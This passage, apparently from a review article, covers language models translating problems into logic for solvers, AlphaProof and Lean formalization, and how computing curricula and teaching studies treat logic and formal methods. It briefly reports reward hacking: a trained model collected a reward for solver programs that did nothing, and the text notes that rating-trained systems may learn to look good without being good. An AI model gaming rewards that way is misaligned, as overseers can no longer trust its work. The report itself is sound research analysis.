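The models' own errors were mostly failures to reach a conclusion. On questions with a definite answer, they wrongly answered "uncertain" in 19% to 47% of cases, depending on the test set, but gave the opposite answer in at most 3.1%. This is why the hybrid method keeps the models' definite answers. When Canoğlu and Qara let the prover overrule those too, it changed only 13 of 2,500, making seven correct answers wrong and correcting three wrong ones.

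The prover's errors came mostly from translation. It changed 378 "uncertain" answers, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 happened because the translated premises contradicted each other. Misreading "either ... or" can cause this. Suppose a company has two rules:

- Anyone who is either a manager or an auditor, but not both, may sign the report.
- Anyone who is both may not sign it.

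Ana is both, so she may not sign. If the translation drops "but not both", the first rule also applies to her, and the premises imply both that she may sign and that she may not. Any statement can be proved from contradictory premises. The prover tries to prove that Ana may sign before it tries to prove that she may not, so it finds a proof and returns "true".

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

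A contradiction at least leaves a trace, because a prover can test whether the premises conflict. Some mistranslations are perfectly consistent. Suppose three people run a race:

- Eve finished ahead of Dan.
- Dan finished ahead of Fay.

If 1 stands for first place, the correct translation is `eve < dan` and `dan < fay`, and Fay came third. A model that treats higher numbers as better would write `eve > dan` and `dan > fay`, and the only solution would be Fay 1, Dan 2 and Eve 3. The solver can validly prove from this translation that Eve came third, even though she came first. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when it confused "above" with "below".

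A test of the final answer may not reveal the error. If the question is whether Dan came second, both translations give yes.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among real translations by language models. Of 950 translations, 260 gave the same verdict as a reference translation but were not logically equivalent to it. An SMT solver can test for equivalence by searching for a situation that satisfies one version but not the other. In the race example, the order Eve, Dan, Fay satisfies only the correct version.

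That check requires a correct translation to compare with, which a system answering a new question does not have. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a language model to judge a translation from the question alone. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent translation, the model ranked the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 83% on translations of FOLIO problems and to 64% on another test set.

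### Translating mathematics and textbooks into Lean

Some models now rarely make errors that stop a program from running. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b made three syntactic errors in total across its tests, while qwen3-coder-next's programs failed to run 1,257 times on one set of puzzles. Errors of meaning are harder to remove. *Sage* (2026) describes a system that faithfully translated 87.4% of a set of olympiad problems into Lean, with four attempts at each.

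A whole theory is harder to translate into formal logic than a single problem, because its definitions depend on each other. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 to translate most of a logic textbook into Lean. Human experts still spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems. Feng and colleagues then asked 17 models to translate parts of the book. The best scored 20.3% under strict marking, which required each definition to be equivalent to the experts' version.

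In one of its mistakes, the AI system left out a condition from the proof rule for "for every". Under the textbook rule, someone who has proved that y has a property may conclude that everything has it, but only if the premises assume nothing about y. Without this condition, one could conclude "everyone is in the audit team" from the premise "y is in the audit team".

Lean accepted the rule because a definition only has to be well formed. After the AI system repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, an expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

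### Whether better models still gain

On a fixed set of problems, adding a logic engine usually helps less when the model already does well alone. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests on ProverQA, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 72% alone and gained 7 points from the hybrid method, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 59% and gained 19. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added their translation checker and extra attempts to a system that already used a solver. Accuracy rose by 42.6 points for the small model gpt-oss-20b but only 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the improvement in such systems seems to come from the extra attempts. In one breakdown, voting among five translations accounted for 9.3 of 11.3 points.

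The gain from a logic engine can return on harder problems. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 working alone solved all 20 of the normal logic puzzles in four families (Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa) but none of the 20 hard ones. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), the best model solved 27% of puzzles when asked directly. GPT-5.2 did far better with more reasoning, but at the highest reasoning setting 35% of requests failed before it returned an answer.

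Both sets of results date from the first half of 2026, and the leading models have improved since then. They can probably solve many of the puzzles that GPT-5 failed to solve. But the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with a puzzle's size, so a solver will do much better than any model reasoning in English once the puzzles are large enough.

The evidence supports using a logic engine for scheduling, configuration and other problems with exact rules and many combinations, but gives little reason to use one for questions that depend on unstated knowledge. Many current models can write and run programs, so a model can often choose for itself whether to use an engine.

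### Learning from a proof checker

Logic has a second use, in training. A proof checker can mark any attempt right or wrong without a human marker, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned in this way:

1. A language model translated a large collection of mathematical problems into Lean, which produced millions of formal statements.
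2. For each statement, AlphaProof's neural network proposed proof steps, and a search procedure tried the most promising ones in Lean.
3. The search succeeded if it found a complete proof of the statement or of its negation.
4. Training then made the network more likely to propose the steps that had worked. The improved network went back to the statements it had not yet settled.

Mistranslations do much less harm when the proofs are used as training examples than when someone wants an answer to the original problem. A badly translated problem is still a mathematical statement, and a correct proof or disproof of it is still a good example to learn from.

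For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them before solving the originals. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

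*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) explains how the original AlphaGeometry worked. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from a figure, but it cannot add new points, which many proofs need. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests a point and the engine continues. The engine also produced the language model's training data by working out the consequences of randomly generated figures. A later system, HAGeo, performs at gold-medal level on geometry problems without a language model, choosing points by simple rules of thumb such as trying midpoints and reflections.

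A solver can also be used to train a model to translate puzzles into logic. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on puzzles that other researchers had generated from logical formulas, so each translation could be checked against the original formula. The model received one point for a right answer and one for a formula equivalent to the original. It lost slightly more than a point for a wrong answer and got nothing for "I don't know", which discouraged guessing. It also received small rewards for a readable answer and for a solver program that ran.

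The trained model solved 97.2% of new puzzles of the same kind. The same model, trained to use tools without the emphasis on solvers and faithful formulas, solved 83.5%. When Sun and Meel removed only the reward for equivalent formulas, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the share of faithful translations fell from 94% to 81%. Some of the model's programs earned the small reward for running even though they only loaded a solver and printed a message.

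The skill carried over only partly to other tasks. On 1,901 puzzles of different kinds, the model scored 59.9%, up from 33.9% before training, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% without this training. On a mathematics competition, the number of correct answers rose from 208 to 212 out of 240.

### Mathematics without a proof assistant

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, language models reached gold-medal level without Lean. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's olympiad problems. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, within the contestants' time limit, and human experts marked them. These results are strong evidence that a model doesn't need a proof assistant to reason well.

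By late 2026, both formal and informal approaches had gone far beyond school competitions. An off-the-shelf model working with Lean had solved nearly all of PutnamBench, and Claude had produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On the informal side, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, more than half of them without Lean code.

A proof assistant is therefore no longer necessary for finding difficult proofs. It is more useful for checking them, because AI systems can now write long proofs in English faster than experts can read and check them.

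### Subjects without a checker

Mathematics is unusual because a program can check the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Ju and Dong describe a similar divide within mathematics. Some AI systems search for new mathematical objects by writing programs and improving those that score well. These systems have broken several records, but they depend on a formula that scores each attempt. No formula can score how illuminating a theory is, and Ju and Dong consider discovering ideas that unify different areas of mathematics an open problem.

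AlphaProof's training suggests one cause of the gap. Lean could check millions of attempted proofs, but no program can check legal strategies or history essays in the same way. Developers have to rely on ratings from people, which are slow and expensive, or from other models, which make mistakes. A system trained on such ratings may learn to produce answers that are rated highly without being good, much as Sun and Meel's model learned to collect a reward for programs that did nothing.

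Part of the gap may also come from measurement, since it is easier to agree that a model has proved a theorem it could not prove last year than that its essays have improved. The olympiad results also show that models can do well on tasks that only people could mark, though written proofs closely resemble tasks with checkable answers.

Many subjects have parts that a program can check. In law, software can confirm that a cited case exists and that a deadline is correct, but not that an argument will persuade a judge. Training a model on the checkable parts should reduce invented citations but may do little to improve its arguments. A logic engine has the same limit in a deployed system. A hospital could use one to block any dose above the maximum for a patient's weight, but a doctor would still have to judge whether the patient should take the drug.

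## How much logic students are required to learn

A hospital that wants such an engine needs someone with some training in logic, who can write its rules and check that they express what the doctors meant. Some teachers complain that logic is disappearing from computing degrees. The main international guidelines still require every computing graduate to learn basic logic as part of discrete mathematics, but they include less logic within AI than they did in 2013. They include slightly more logic programming, and formal methods are still optional.

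### How the guidelines count hours

The current guidelines, CS2023, measure teaching in *instructional hours*, meaning hours in the classroom. Homework is extra, and a typical course has about 40 of these hours. ACM/IEEE-CS/AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024) sorts topics into three groups:

- **CS Core** topics are for every graduate. They take 270 hours, or nearly seven courses.
- **KA Core** topics are for students who study a knowledge area in depth. There are 17 knowledge areas, including AI and security, and each department chooses which ones to emphasize.
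- **Non-core** topics are optional.

The previous edition, CS2013, had two tiers of core topics. Departments had to teach all 165 hours of Tier 1 and at least 80% of the 143 hours in Tier 2. They could therefore leave out up to 28 hours of Tier 2. All ten core hours of AI were in Tier 2, so a department could follow the guidelines without teaching any AI.

Eaton and Epstein treat Tier 2 as roughly equivalent to the KA Core, but a department had to teach most of Tier 2, whereas it can skip the KA Core of any area it does not emphasize. A topic that moved from Tier 2 to the KA Core is therefore closer to optional than it was before.

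### AI in 2013 and 2023

The 2013 hours below come from ACM's CS2013 chapter *AI*, and the 2023 hours come from its successor, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A dash means that CS2013 had no such unit.

| Unit | CS2013, Tier 2 | CS2023, CS Core | CS2023, KA Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 4 | 6 |
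| Applications and societal impact | – | 3 | 3 |
| Logical representation and reasoning | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 18 |

The CS Core includes 16 hours of AI, but the official total is 12. Three of the search hours also belong to algorithms, and one of the knowledge representation hours also belongs to mathematics. The guidelines count these four hours only under the other subject to avoid counting them twice, so that the 17 areas add up to 270 hours. Eaton and Epstein count all 16 hours, or 5.9% of the CS Core, which is a better guide to how much AI students learn.

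Machine learning has grown. Knowledge representation has changed more than the difference in hours shows, because its content changed too. In 2013 the three hours were mostly about logic. They included a review of propositional and predicate logic, resolution for propositional logic, and two ways of applying rules. *Forward chaining* works from known facts to new ones, and *backward chaining* works from a query to the facts that would support it, as Prolog does. Students had to translate English sentences into predicate logic, convert them to clauses and answer a query by resolution. Only the last topic on the list was about probability.

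In CS2023, one of the two CS Core hours is the probability hour shared with mathematics. The other has to cover symbolic representations, learned representations, graphical models and Bayesian inference (revising a probability in light of evidence). Every student is still supposed to learn to encode a problem in logic, but a lecturer who kept to these hours would have well under an hour to teach it. The two KA Core hours cover only probability and decision-making.

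The earlier example of a system that handles login requests shows the difference. In 2013 an examiner might have asked students to prove by resolution that the system logs every request. An examiner today is more likely to ask how worried to be about an alert. Suppose 1% of logins are attacks, and an alarm flags 90% of attacks and 5% of honest logins. It then flags 0.9% of all logins correctly and 4.95% wrongly. The probability that a flagged login is an attack is

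$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.0495} \approx 0.15.$$

This is a useful skill, but it does not help anyone check whether a rule has an exception.

Resolution and chaining moved to the unit on logical representation and reasoning, which also covers Prolog, answer set programming and expert systems. The whole unit is Non-core. Its learning outcomes include the three logic skills from 2013, almost word for word. The committee also suggests a 38-hour introductory AI course that omits this unit but includes five hours from an optional unit on probability.

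### Logic in mathematics and programming courses

Most of the compulsory logic is outside the AI chapter. ACM's *MF*, the CS2013 chapter on discrete structures, gave basic logic nine Tier 1 hours, covering truth tables, normal forms, rules of inference, quantifiers and the limits of propositional and predicate logic. It gave proof techniques such as induction another ten Tier 1 hours and one Tier 2 hour.

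CS2023 does not set separate hours for logic, which is one of eight topics that share 29 CS Core hours of discrete mathematics. The 2013 chapter had 33 core hours, excluding probability, which CS2023 treats separately. If logic kept the same share, it would now get about eight hours, so its hours have probably fallen only slightly. Total core hours for mathematics rose from 41 to 55, partly because CS2023 adds statistics and linear algebra. The AI chapter also lists predicate logic and logic-based proofs among the mathematics students need.

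Logic programming was an elective with no core hours in ACM's *PL*, the 2013 chapter on programming languages. CS2023 gives it three KA Core hours, one of which it shares with mathematics. That is probably enough to explain unification and work through a few short programs. Prolog therefore ranks higher in the programming languages area than in AI, where it is Non-core.

Formal methods remain optional. They were an elective in *SE*, ACM's 2013 chapter on software engineering, and are now Non-core in both software engineering and programming languages.

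| Subject | CS2013 | CS2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic logic | 9 Tier 1 hours | Part of 29 CS Core hours |
| Logic programming | Elective | 3 KA Core hours |
| Formal methods | Elective | Non-core |

The optional material on formal methods is extensive. In the programming languages area alone, it includes specification languages, proof assistants, model checking and software verified with preconditions and postconditions. The task force suggests five hours on these methods in an advanced course on implementing programming languages. Students can graduate without studying formal methods, though the task force says in the same chapter that they must apply the highest standards when using these methods to build safe systems.

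### The return of constraint satisfaction

The committees had to keep the core small enough for small departments. Eaton and Epstein say that smaller programs wanted a smaller core, while larger programs and industry wanted a larger one. They call the result "one-size-fits-none". Members of the AI committee also disagreed about what to include.

Constraint satisfaction was part of the four Tier 2 hours on search in 2013, but the October 2023 draft made it Non-core. After reviewers protested, the committee moved it to the KA Core and, as ACM's revision report records, raised the KA Core hours for search from four to six.

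One reviewer had also proposed a learning outcome, which the committee adopted almost unchanged. Students should model a logic puzzle or Sudoku as a constraint satisfaction problem, solve it by backtracking, and find out how much *arc consistency* reduces the search. Arc consistency removes any value that has no compatible value in a related position. For example, if one Sudoku cell must be 4, the solver removes 4 from every other cell in that row before it starts guessing.

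Both reviewers quoted in the report wanted the topic in the CS Core, at least ideally. It ended up in the KA Core, so its place is still less secure than it was in 2013.

### The dispute over formal methods

Supporters of formal methods asked for a much bigger change. Petre dates their campaign to a December 2022 meeting of Formal Methods Europe, an association of researchers and practitioners. Brijesh Dongol, who sat on the CS2023 committee for programming languages, reported that the draft contained very little on formal methods, all of it elective. The group contacted the chairs of the curriculum project, who asked whether all computer scientists need the subject, whether it matters outside safety-critical industries, and whether existing courses are already good enough.

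The group answered with three white papers on teaching formal methods. Broy and colleagues, who addressed the question about every computer scientist, reject a statement that "we cannot state that every computer science graduate will need to use formal methods". They do not name the statement's source in their abstract, but the statement expresses the same doubt as the chairs' question.

Requiring logic in the CS Core only if graduates will use it would hold it to a stricter test than CS2023 applies to other subjects. The CS Core includes four hours of graphics and nine of computer architecture, although many graduates will never write a graphics program or design a processor. Broy and colleagues make the same point about databases, which have ten hours. Lack of time is a better objection to requiring more logic, because every new compulsory hour either replaces something else or makes the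 core harder for small departments to teach.

The 2013 guidelines (CS2013) included AI under the name "Intelligent Systems", with ten Tier 2 hours. One of the campaigners' weaker arguments is based on the mistaken belief that AI was left out. On the Formal Methods Europe website, Luigia Petre and Ana Cavalcanti call it "incomprehensible" that formal methods are not a core subject, and compare this with AI's supposed absence from those guidelines.

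CS2023 kept formal methods optional and included a one-page summary of the white papers. The paper by Broy and colleagues, which makes the full argument, came out in June 2024, five months after the guidelines and too late to affect them.

The group's draft of a separate knowledge area has eight proposed units: correctness, the reasons for specification, specification, modelling, analysis, proof, tools and applications. Under Petre's timetable, the group takes comments on one part of the draft at a time. It planned to ask in October and November 2026 which topics should be core and which elective, and to finish revising the last part by March 2028. The ACM revises its guidelines about once a decade, so the next full edition may not appear until the early 2030s.

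Broy and colleagues also discuss spreading formal methods across the existing knowledge areas instead of creating a separate one. This would fit better with Dongol and colleagues' claim that their first two levels need no extra teaching hours. If lecturers can teach students to write assertions while explaining loops, the ACM could add that skill to the compulsory programming units without adding hours. A separate area makes more sense for proof assistants and model checkers, which need their own teaching time, but it would be easier for a department to skip.

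### How many universities teach formal methods

Universities do not have to follow the guidelines, and Petre and Cavalcanti think that probably none follows them exactly. Petre estimates that 15–25% of universities teach formal methods. The estimate is 60–80% for leading research universities and 20–40% for mid-tier ones, while many others teach none.

These figures are very weak evidence. Petre cites no survey or count for them. They include optional courses, graduate courses and short modules within other subjects, so they do not show how many universities require formal methods. It is unclear whether the 15–25% refers to all universities or only to the 75% or so that Petre estimates teach computer science. If it refers to all universities, the share among those that teach computer science is 20–33%.

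Even the number of universities in the world is uncertain. Petre's slides give figures from about 15,000, which covers only 78 countries, to 50,000.

### Logic at New York University and the Technion

Teachers' accounts are more informative, though each describes only one or two places. Davis, who by 2022 had taught undergraduate AI at New York University 14 times since 1983, spends three of the course's 14 weeks on logic. In a 40-hour course that would be between eight and nine hours, which is about the total for basic logic in CS2013 and far more than the amount expected in an AI course under CS2023.

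The three weeks cover propositional logic, the DPLL procedure, translating planning problems into clauses, expressing facts in predicate logic, and Datalog. About 90% of students answer the exam question on DPLL perfectly. Translating problems into logic is harder. Strong students master it, average students make mistakes on tricky examples, and weak students are lost. Davis says students still find logic less confusing than the basics of probability, which come next.

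CS2023 requires students to learn translation into logic, which Davis's students find hard, and makes the procedures, which they find easy, optional. This is sensible because machines can run the procedures, while people still have to judge whether a translation is right. But if average students struggle with translation after three weeks of logic, a fraction of an hour will not teach them to do it reliably.

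Davis's course is an elective, with almost 100 students a semester in 2022, up from about 15 ten years earlier. The logic that New York University requires of all computer science students is much more limited, consisting of some propositional logic in a discrete mathematics course. The department listed a graduate course called Logic in Computer Science, but nobody had taught it for many years. A few computer science students take the philosophy department's introductory logic course instead.

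*Teaching Logic for Computer Science* (Makowsky, 2015) reports that leading departments had removed logic from their compulsory three-year programs, a change that worries logicians. It names only ETH Zurich, where logic had strong support but narrowly lost a vote. Those who wanted to drop the course did not dispute that logic was important, but argued that students had too little time for it. One named department is not enough to establish a general trend, but the same argument about time shaped CS2023.

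Makowsky taught at the Technion in Israel, where a course called Sets and Logic for Computer Science was compulsory. Close to 400 students enrolled each year. The course had three hours of lectures and two of tutorials each week for 13 weeks, a total of 65 hours. A large department could evidently fit in much more logic than either set of guidelines requires.

Makowsky partly blames logic teachers, who he thinks spend too long on theorems about logic itself, such as the completeness theorem. Computer scientists need to define things precisely and to notice which properties of a definition are accidental. For example, mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. In one construction, 1 is an element of 3, and in another it is not, although both give the same arithmetic. Makowsky calls such unintended properties "side effects", and thinks students should learn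 to look for them in hardware and software too.

Makowsky also reports that even advanced students find it surprisingly difficult to write a formula stating that a graph is connected, and then to check the formula by reading it. Like Valmari and Halttunen, he would introduce second-order logic early because it can express such properties. A department that wants to keep compulsory logic might therefore do better to change the course than to defend it as it is. Makowsky recommends teaching logic if students later take at least three of six related subjects, such as databases, algorithms or verification.

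### Courses in other countries

Course descriptions from several other countries show that logic programming and formal methods are often electives:

- **Poland.** AGH University's *Logic Programming*, a course description for 2022–23, lists the subject as an elective with 14 hours of lectures. The degree is in computer science and intelligent systems, so even students who chose an AI-related degree could skip it.
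- **Germany.** The University of Marburg's *Formal Methods in Software Engineering* (2023) describes a "compulsory elective", which usually means that students must choose a certain number of modules from a list. It involves 90 hours of attendance, more than twice as much as a typical course in CS2023.
- **Pakistan.** Quaid-i-Azam University's *Formal Methods for Software Engineering* is an elective that covers predicate logic, temporal logic and model checkers.
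- **Turkey.** Atılım University offers formal specification as an elective in software engineering.

Some universities teach Prolog in far more depth than CS2023 suggests. Imperial College London's *Prolog* describes a module with ten hours of lectures and more than ten hours of supervised laboratory work. Students start with unification and negation as failure, then write parsers and programs that interpret other programs. A timed laboratory exam counts for 80% of the mark.

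The University of Manchester's *BSc Computer Science* includes a course with two Prolog textbooks on its reading list and a practical assessment worth 70%. The Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania teaches logic programming to bachelor's students. The International Center for Computational Logic's *Foundations of Logic Programming* describes a course at TU Dresden in winter 2025 that covers Prolog and answer set programming. These examples show that universities still teach logic programming, but not that students have to take it.

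Such courses teach Prolog for the ideas behind it, which programmers can also apply, though less conveniently, in other languages. The case for them does not depend on jobs that use Prolog. In a 2023 syllabus at California State University, Northridge, Dewey writes "Honestly, probably not" in answer to whether students will ever use the language again.

This sample is small and some of the descriptions are several years old, so it cannot show what share of degrees require logic. The two compulsory examples are a full course at the Technion and a short introduction within discrete mathematics at New York University, so requirements can differ much more between two universities than between the 2013 and 2023 guidelines.

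### New courses with Lean

Some undergraduate courses, mostly in mathematics, also use Lean. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025) describes several. From 2014 to 2018, Avigad, Lewis and van Doorn taught one that treated ordinary mathematical prose, symbolic logic and Lean as three separate languages, so that students would not confuse them. In 2022 the Université Grenoble-Alpes added a first-year course to its main mathematics class in which students used both Lean and another tool, Edukera. Heather Macbeth taught a first-year course, The Mechanics of Proof, at Fordham University.

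Other courses have relied on volunteers. *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) describes 11 extra sessions over one semester for first-year students at the University of Zurich who chose to attend. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) draws partly on three runs of a course that used a proof assistant to teach logic itself. Students could immediately test a conjecture, such as one about which axioms distinguish one logic of necessity and possibility from another. The groups were small and self-selected.

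*Bad Foundations and Manipulable Objects* (Ochs, 2026) discusses teaching a second calculus course to students who know no logic. Ochs writes that the "right way" to help them would be to teach them logic, but the syllabus is too large. Ochs wanted software that was easy to install and would take up only a small part of each class, and so chose the algebra program Maxima. The students see Lean only briefly, as a curiosity.

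## Do graduates benefit from learning logic?

Every hour of logic in a degree takes time from another subject, so its supporters need to show that graduates benefit. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, in which working programmers have tended to rate logic as moderately useful and formal methods as much less useful. Specialists in formal methods reply that programmers lack the training to use them. Experiments could help settle the question, but there seem to be few. AI systems that write code and proofs have also since changed what graduates need to know.

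### Surveys of working programmers

Valmari and Halttunen summarize five surveys about the subjects that software professionals need. Timothy Lethbridge published the first around 2000, when universities taught programmers much the same mathematics as other engineers. Kitchenham and colleagues criticized how Lethbridge collected his data, and instead surveyed graduates of four English universities. Puhakka and Ala-Mutka put most of Lethbridge's questions to Finnish professionals in 2004, and in 2007 Surakka compared the views of Finnish developers, lecturers and students. A more recent survey covered people who had graduated in Turkey and were working in 13 countries.

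| Survey | Who answered | Logic | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethbridge | 186 people, through an open call | Middle third of 75 topics | Formal specification also in the middle third |
| Kitchenham and colleagues | 30 of 240 graduates | Mathematical topics overtaught in general | Formal specification the most overtaught topic |
| Puhakka and Ala-Mutka | 212 members of a Finnish computing association | 28th of 72 topics | Formal specification 44th, formal program verification 53rd |
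| Surakka | 11 developers, 19 lecturers, 24 master's students | 2.8, 2.9 and 1.7 out of 4 | Not included |
| Graduates from Turkey | 628 people | One of the two most-used mathematics courses, but used no more than "sometimes" on average | – |

"Overtaught" means roughly that people had learned more about a topic than they still remembered. The dash means Valmari and Halttunen report no result.

The 2004 survey gives the most detail. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave logic an average of 2.7 for usefulness at work, more than any other mathematical topic. They had little use for formal methods, giving formal specification 1.9 and formal program verification 1.6. But they cared about the problems these methods address, and gave 3.9 to gathering requirements and 3.7 to testing, which are less formal ways to find out what a program should do and whether it does it.

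Some supporters of compulsory logic say it improves how people think even if they never use it at work. Puhakka and Ala-Mutka asked respondents separately how much each topic had influenced their thinking. Apart from physics, no topic scored more than 0.4 points higher for influence than for usefulness, so logic scored at most 3.1 for influence and formal verification at most 2.0. People may not notice how a course has shaped their thinking, but these answers give the argument little support.

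### How far to trust the ratings

Four of the five surveys are now about 20 years old. In the 2004 survey, artificial intelligence ranked 61st of 72 topics, below formal verification. The ratings describe the work people were doing at the time and are a poor guide to what later graduates would need.

The samples are also weak. Lethbridge's respondents chose to take part, seven in eight of the English graduates did not reply, and Surakka heard from only 11 developers. Still, the surveys used different methods and broadly agree, so one unusual sample is less likely to explain the results.

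The ratings are also hard to interpret because people who had studied a topic tended to rate it as more useful. Puhakka and Ala-Mutka found this for most topics, with differences as large as 0.9 points for combinatorics and 1.1 for parallel and distributed computing. Training may help people see uses that others miss. For example, a programmer who has never heard of a loop invariant is unlikely to write one. But people may also choose courses that suit the jobs they want, or want to believe their effort was worthwhile. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

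The difference is probably too small to bring formal verification level with testing. Even with 1.1 points added, its average would be only 2.7, a full point below that of testing.

Kitchenham and colleagues cited an argument that many engineers had never learned to use logic as a practical tool, and suggested that lecturers might need to teach it differently. They did not conclude that universities should drop mathematics. It is also possible that people come to value logic only after some time at work. Surakka's 11 developers rated it more than a point higher than the students did, but they are too few to show this.

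### Surveys of formal methods specialists

Specialists put much of the blame on education. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 experts to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. The 130 who replied included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize.

The experts could choose up to 12 factors that limit the use of formal methods in industry. Engineers' lack of training was the most common choice, at 71.5%. About 67% chose the limitations of academic tools, and 64% the steep learning curve. Only 13% thought that other approaches to software quality worked better. Because each expert could choose several factors, the 71.5% does not mean that most consider training the main problem.

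*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) is a survey of 216 volunteers, half of whom had applied formal methods as engineers or consultants. The respondents rated skills and education as the second most difficult challenge, after making the methods work on large systems. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people from nine organizations in US aerospace, including NASA and Boeing. Education was again among the three main barriers.

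These samples lean toward people already involved in formal methods, the opposite way from the surveys of programmers. Garavel and colleagues picked their experts by hand, many of whom have built careers on formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler recruited partly through specialist groups and estimate that only 1–2% of the people they reached responded. They also found that people with more experience of a technique were more likely to plan to use it again. As with the Finnish ratings, experience may create enthusiasm, or people who dislike a technique may give it up early.

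Both sets of answers could be true. A programmer without training or good tools will get little use from formal methods and will say so in a survey. But training would not remove every barrier. In the expert survey, 56% said that many companies give too little attention to software quality and security, and employers who do not want proofs will place little value on a graduate's ability to write them. Even among the experts, 38% thought it definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, though several complained that the question was vague.

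### What teachers report

None of the surveys compares the performance of similar students with and without a logic course on a task such as finding a bug or writing a specification, so they cannot show whether the course helps. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also describe strong evidence about formal methods in general as scarce, and the existing evidence as largely anecdotal and rarely based on comparisons.

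Several studies of logic teaching compare teaching methods and do not measure whether graduates benefit from learning logic. *Teaching logic programming* (Semerikov, Mintii and Moiseienko, 2025) reviews research on courses in Prolog and related languages. In one experiment it cites, students who watched visualizations of running programs did significantly better on a later test than students taught traditionally. This result is useful to a lecturer who already teaches such a course, but it does not show whether a department should offer one.

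According to the review, students find logic programming hard because most have learned to write instructions in order, and now have to describe a problem and let Prolog search for a solution. In Java, for example, `x = x + 1` increases x by one, but in Prolog `X is X + 1` fails if X already has a value, because no number is one more than itself. Students also have trouble following unification and backtracking, and many doubt that they will use the language. Semerikov and colleagues recommend visual tools, interesting problems and links to other subjects.

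A second-year AI course at Swansea University follows some of this advice. Sartor and Wyner, in *Teaching Prolog and Logic Programming with Jupyter Notebooks*, explain that students learn machine learning elsewhere in the degree but otherwise get little chance to use logic. Students work in notebooks, which are web pages that combine explanations, runnable Prolog code and automatic tests that check their answers immediately. One example is a Sudoku game whose rules students can read and change to make a new version of the puzzle. Sartor and Wyner want students to recognize when a short program with explicit rules is a better choice than generative AI. From their impressions in class, they believe the notebooks make Prolog easier to start, but they have not carried out a user study.

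Another group teaches Logica, a language that extends Datalog and translates programs into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *From Logic Programming to Programming in Logica*, Skvortsov, Xia and colleagues report that students who already know some logic programming learn Logica quickly and become much more productive than they were in SQL. Experienced engineers without that background find the change much harder. The group has therefore designed eleven modules that start with facts and rules and leave recursion until the eighth. The last module addresses the common frustration that a declarative program's running time is hard to predict from its code.

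If these observations are right, learning one logic language makes the next one easier to learn. This benefit is fairly narrow, and Skvortsov and colleagues have not yet collected data on whether the modules work.

The best description of how logic might teach a more general skill comes from a summer course for 16 high-school students in Texas. Yuen, Reyes and Zhang (2018), in *Introducing Computer Science to High School Students through Logic Programming*, describe how the students learned answer set programming by rewriting English sentences until they were precise enough to become rules. Defining a grandparent, for instance, took three steps:

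1. The students start by describing a grandparent of Y as "a parent of a parent of Y". The second "parent" is awkward because it refers both to a person and to that person's relationship with Y.
2. They call the unnamed person Z. Now X counts as Y's grandparent if X is a parent of some person Z, who is in turn a parent of Y.
3. They translate this description into a rule, `grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)`.

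The exercise makes students notice a person whom the English sentence doesn't name, and anyone who writes a specification has to notice such omissions. Yuen and colleagues conclude that logic programming is a workable first approach to computing at school. But the program admitted only students with good grades and references, all of them had programmed before, and there was no comparison group. The study shows that able teenagers can do this work, but not whether they became better at stating requirements elsewhere.

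### Verifying programs with AI help

Two experiments from 2025 tested how well people verify programs when they can ask a language model for help. Their results seem to conflict.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs written in Eiffel, a language with built-in preconditions and postconditions. An automatic prover checked each repair. In one program, which modelled a 24-hour clock, the bug was in the specification. The precondition for setting the hour allowed the value 24, although the hour always had to be below 24.

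Huang and colleagues randomly assigned the programmers to two groups. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and 15 had no AI help. The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Nobody with AI help solved the hardest task. Some people got stuck in what the researchers call a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggested a plausible repair, the prover rejected it, and the programmer kept trying to make it work.

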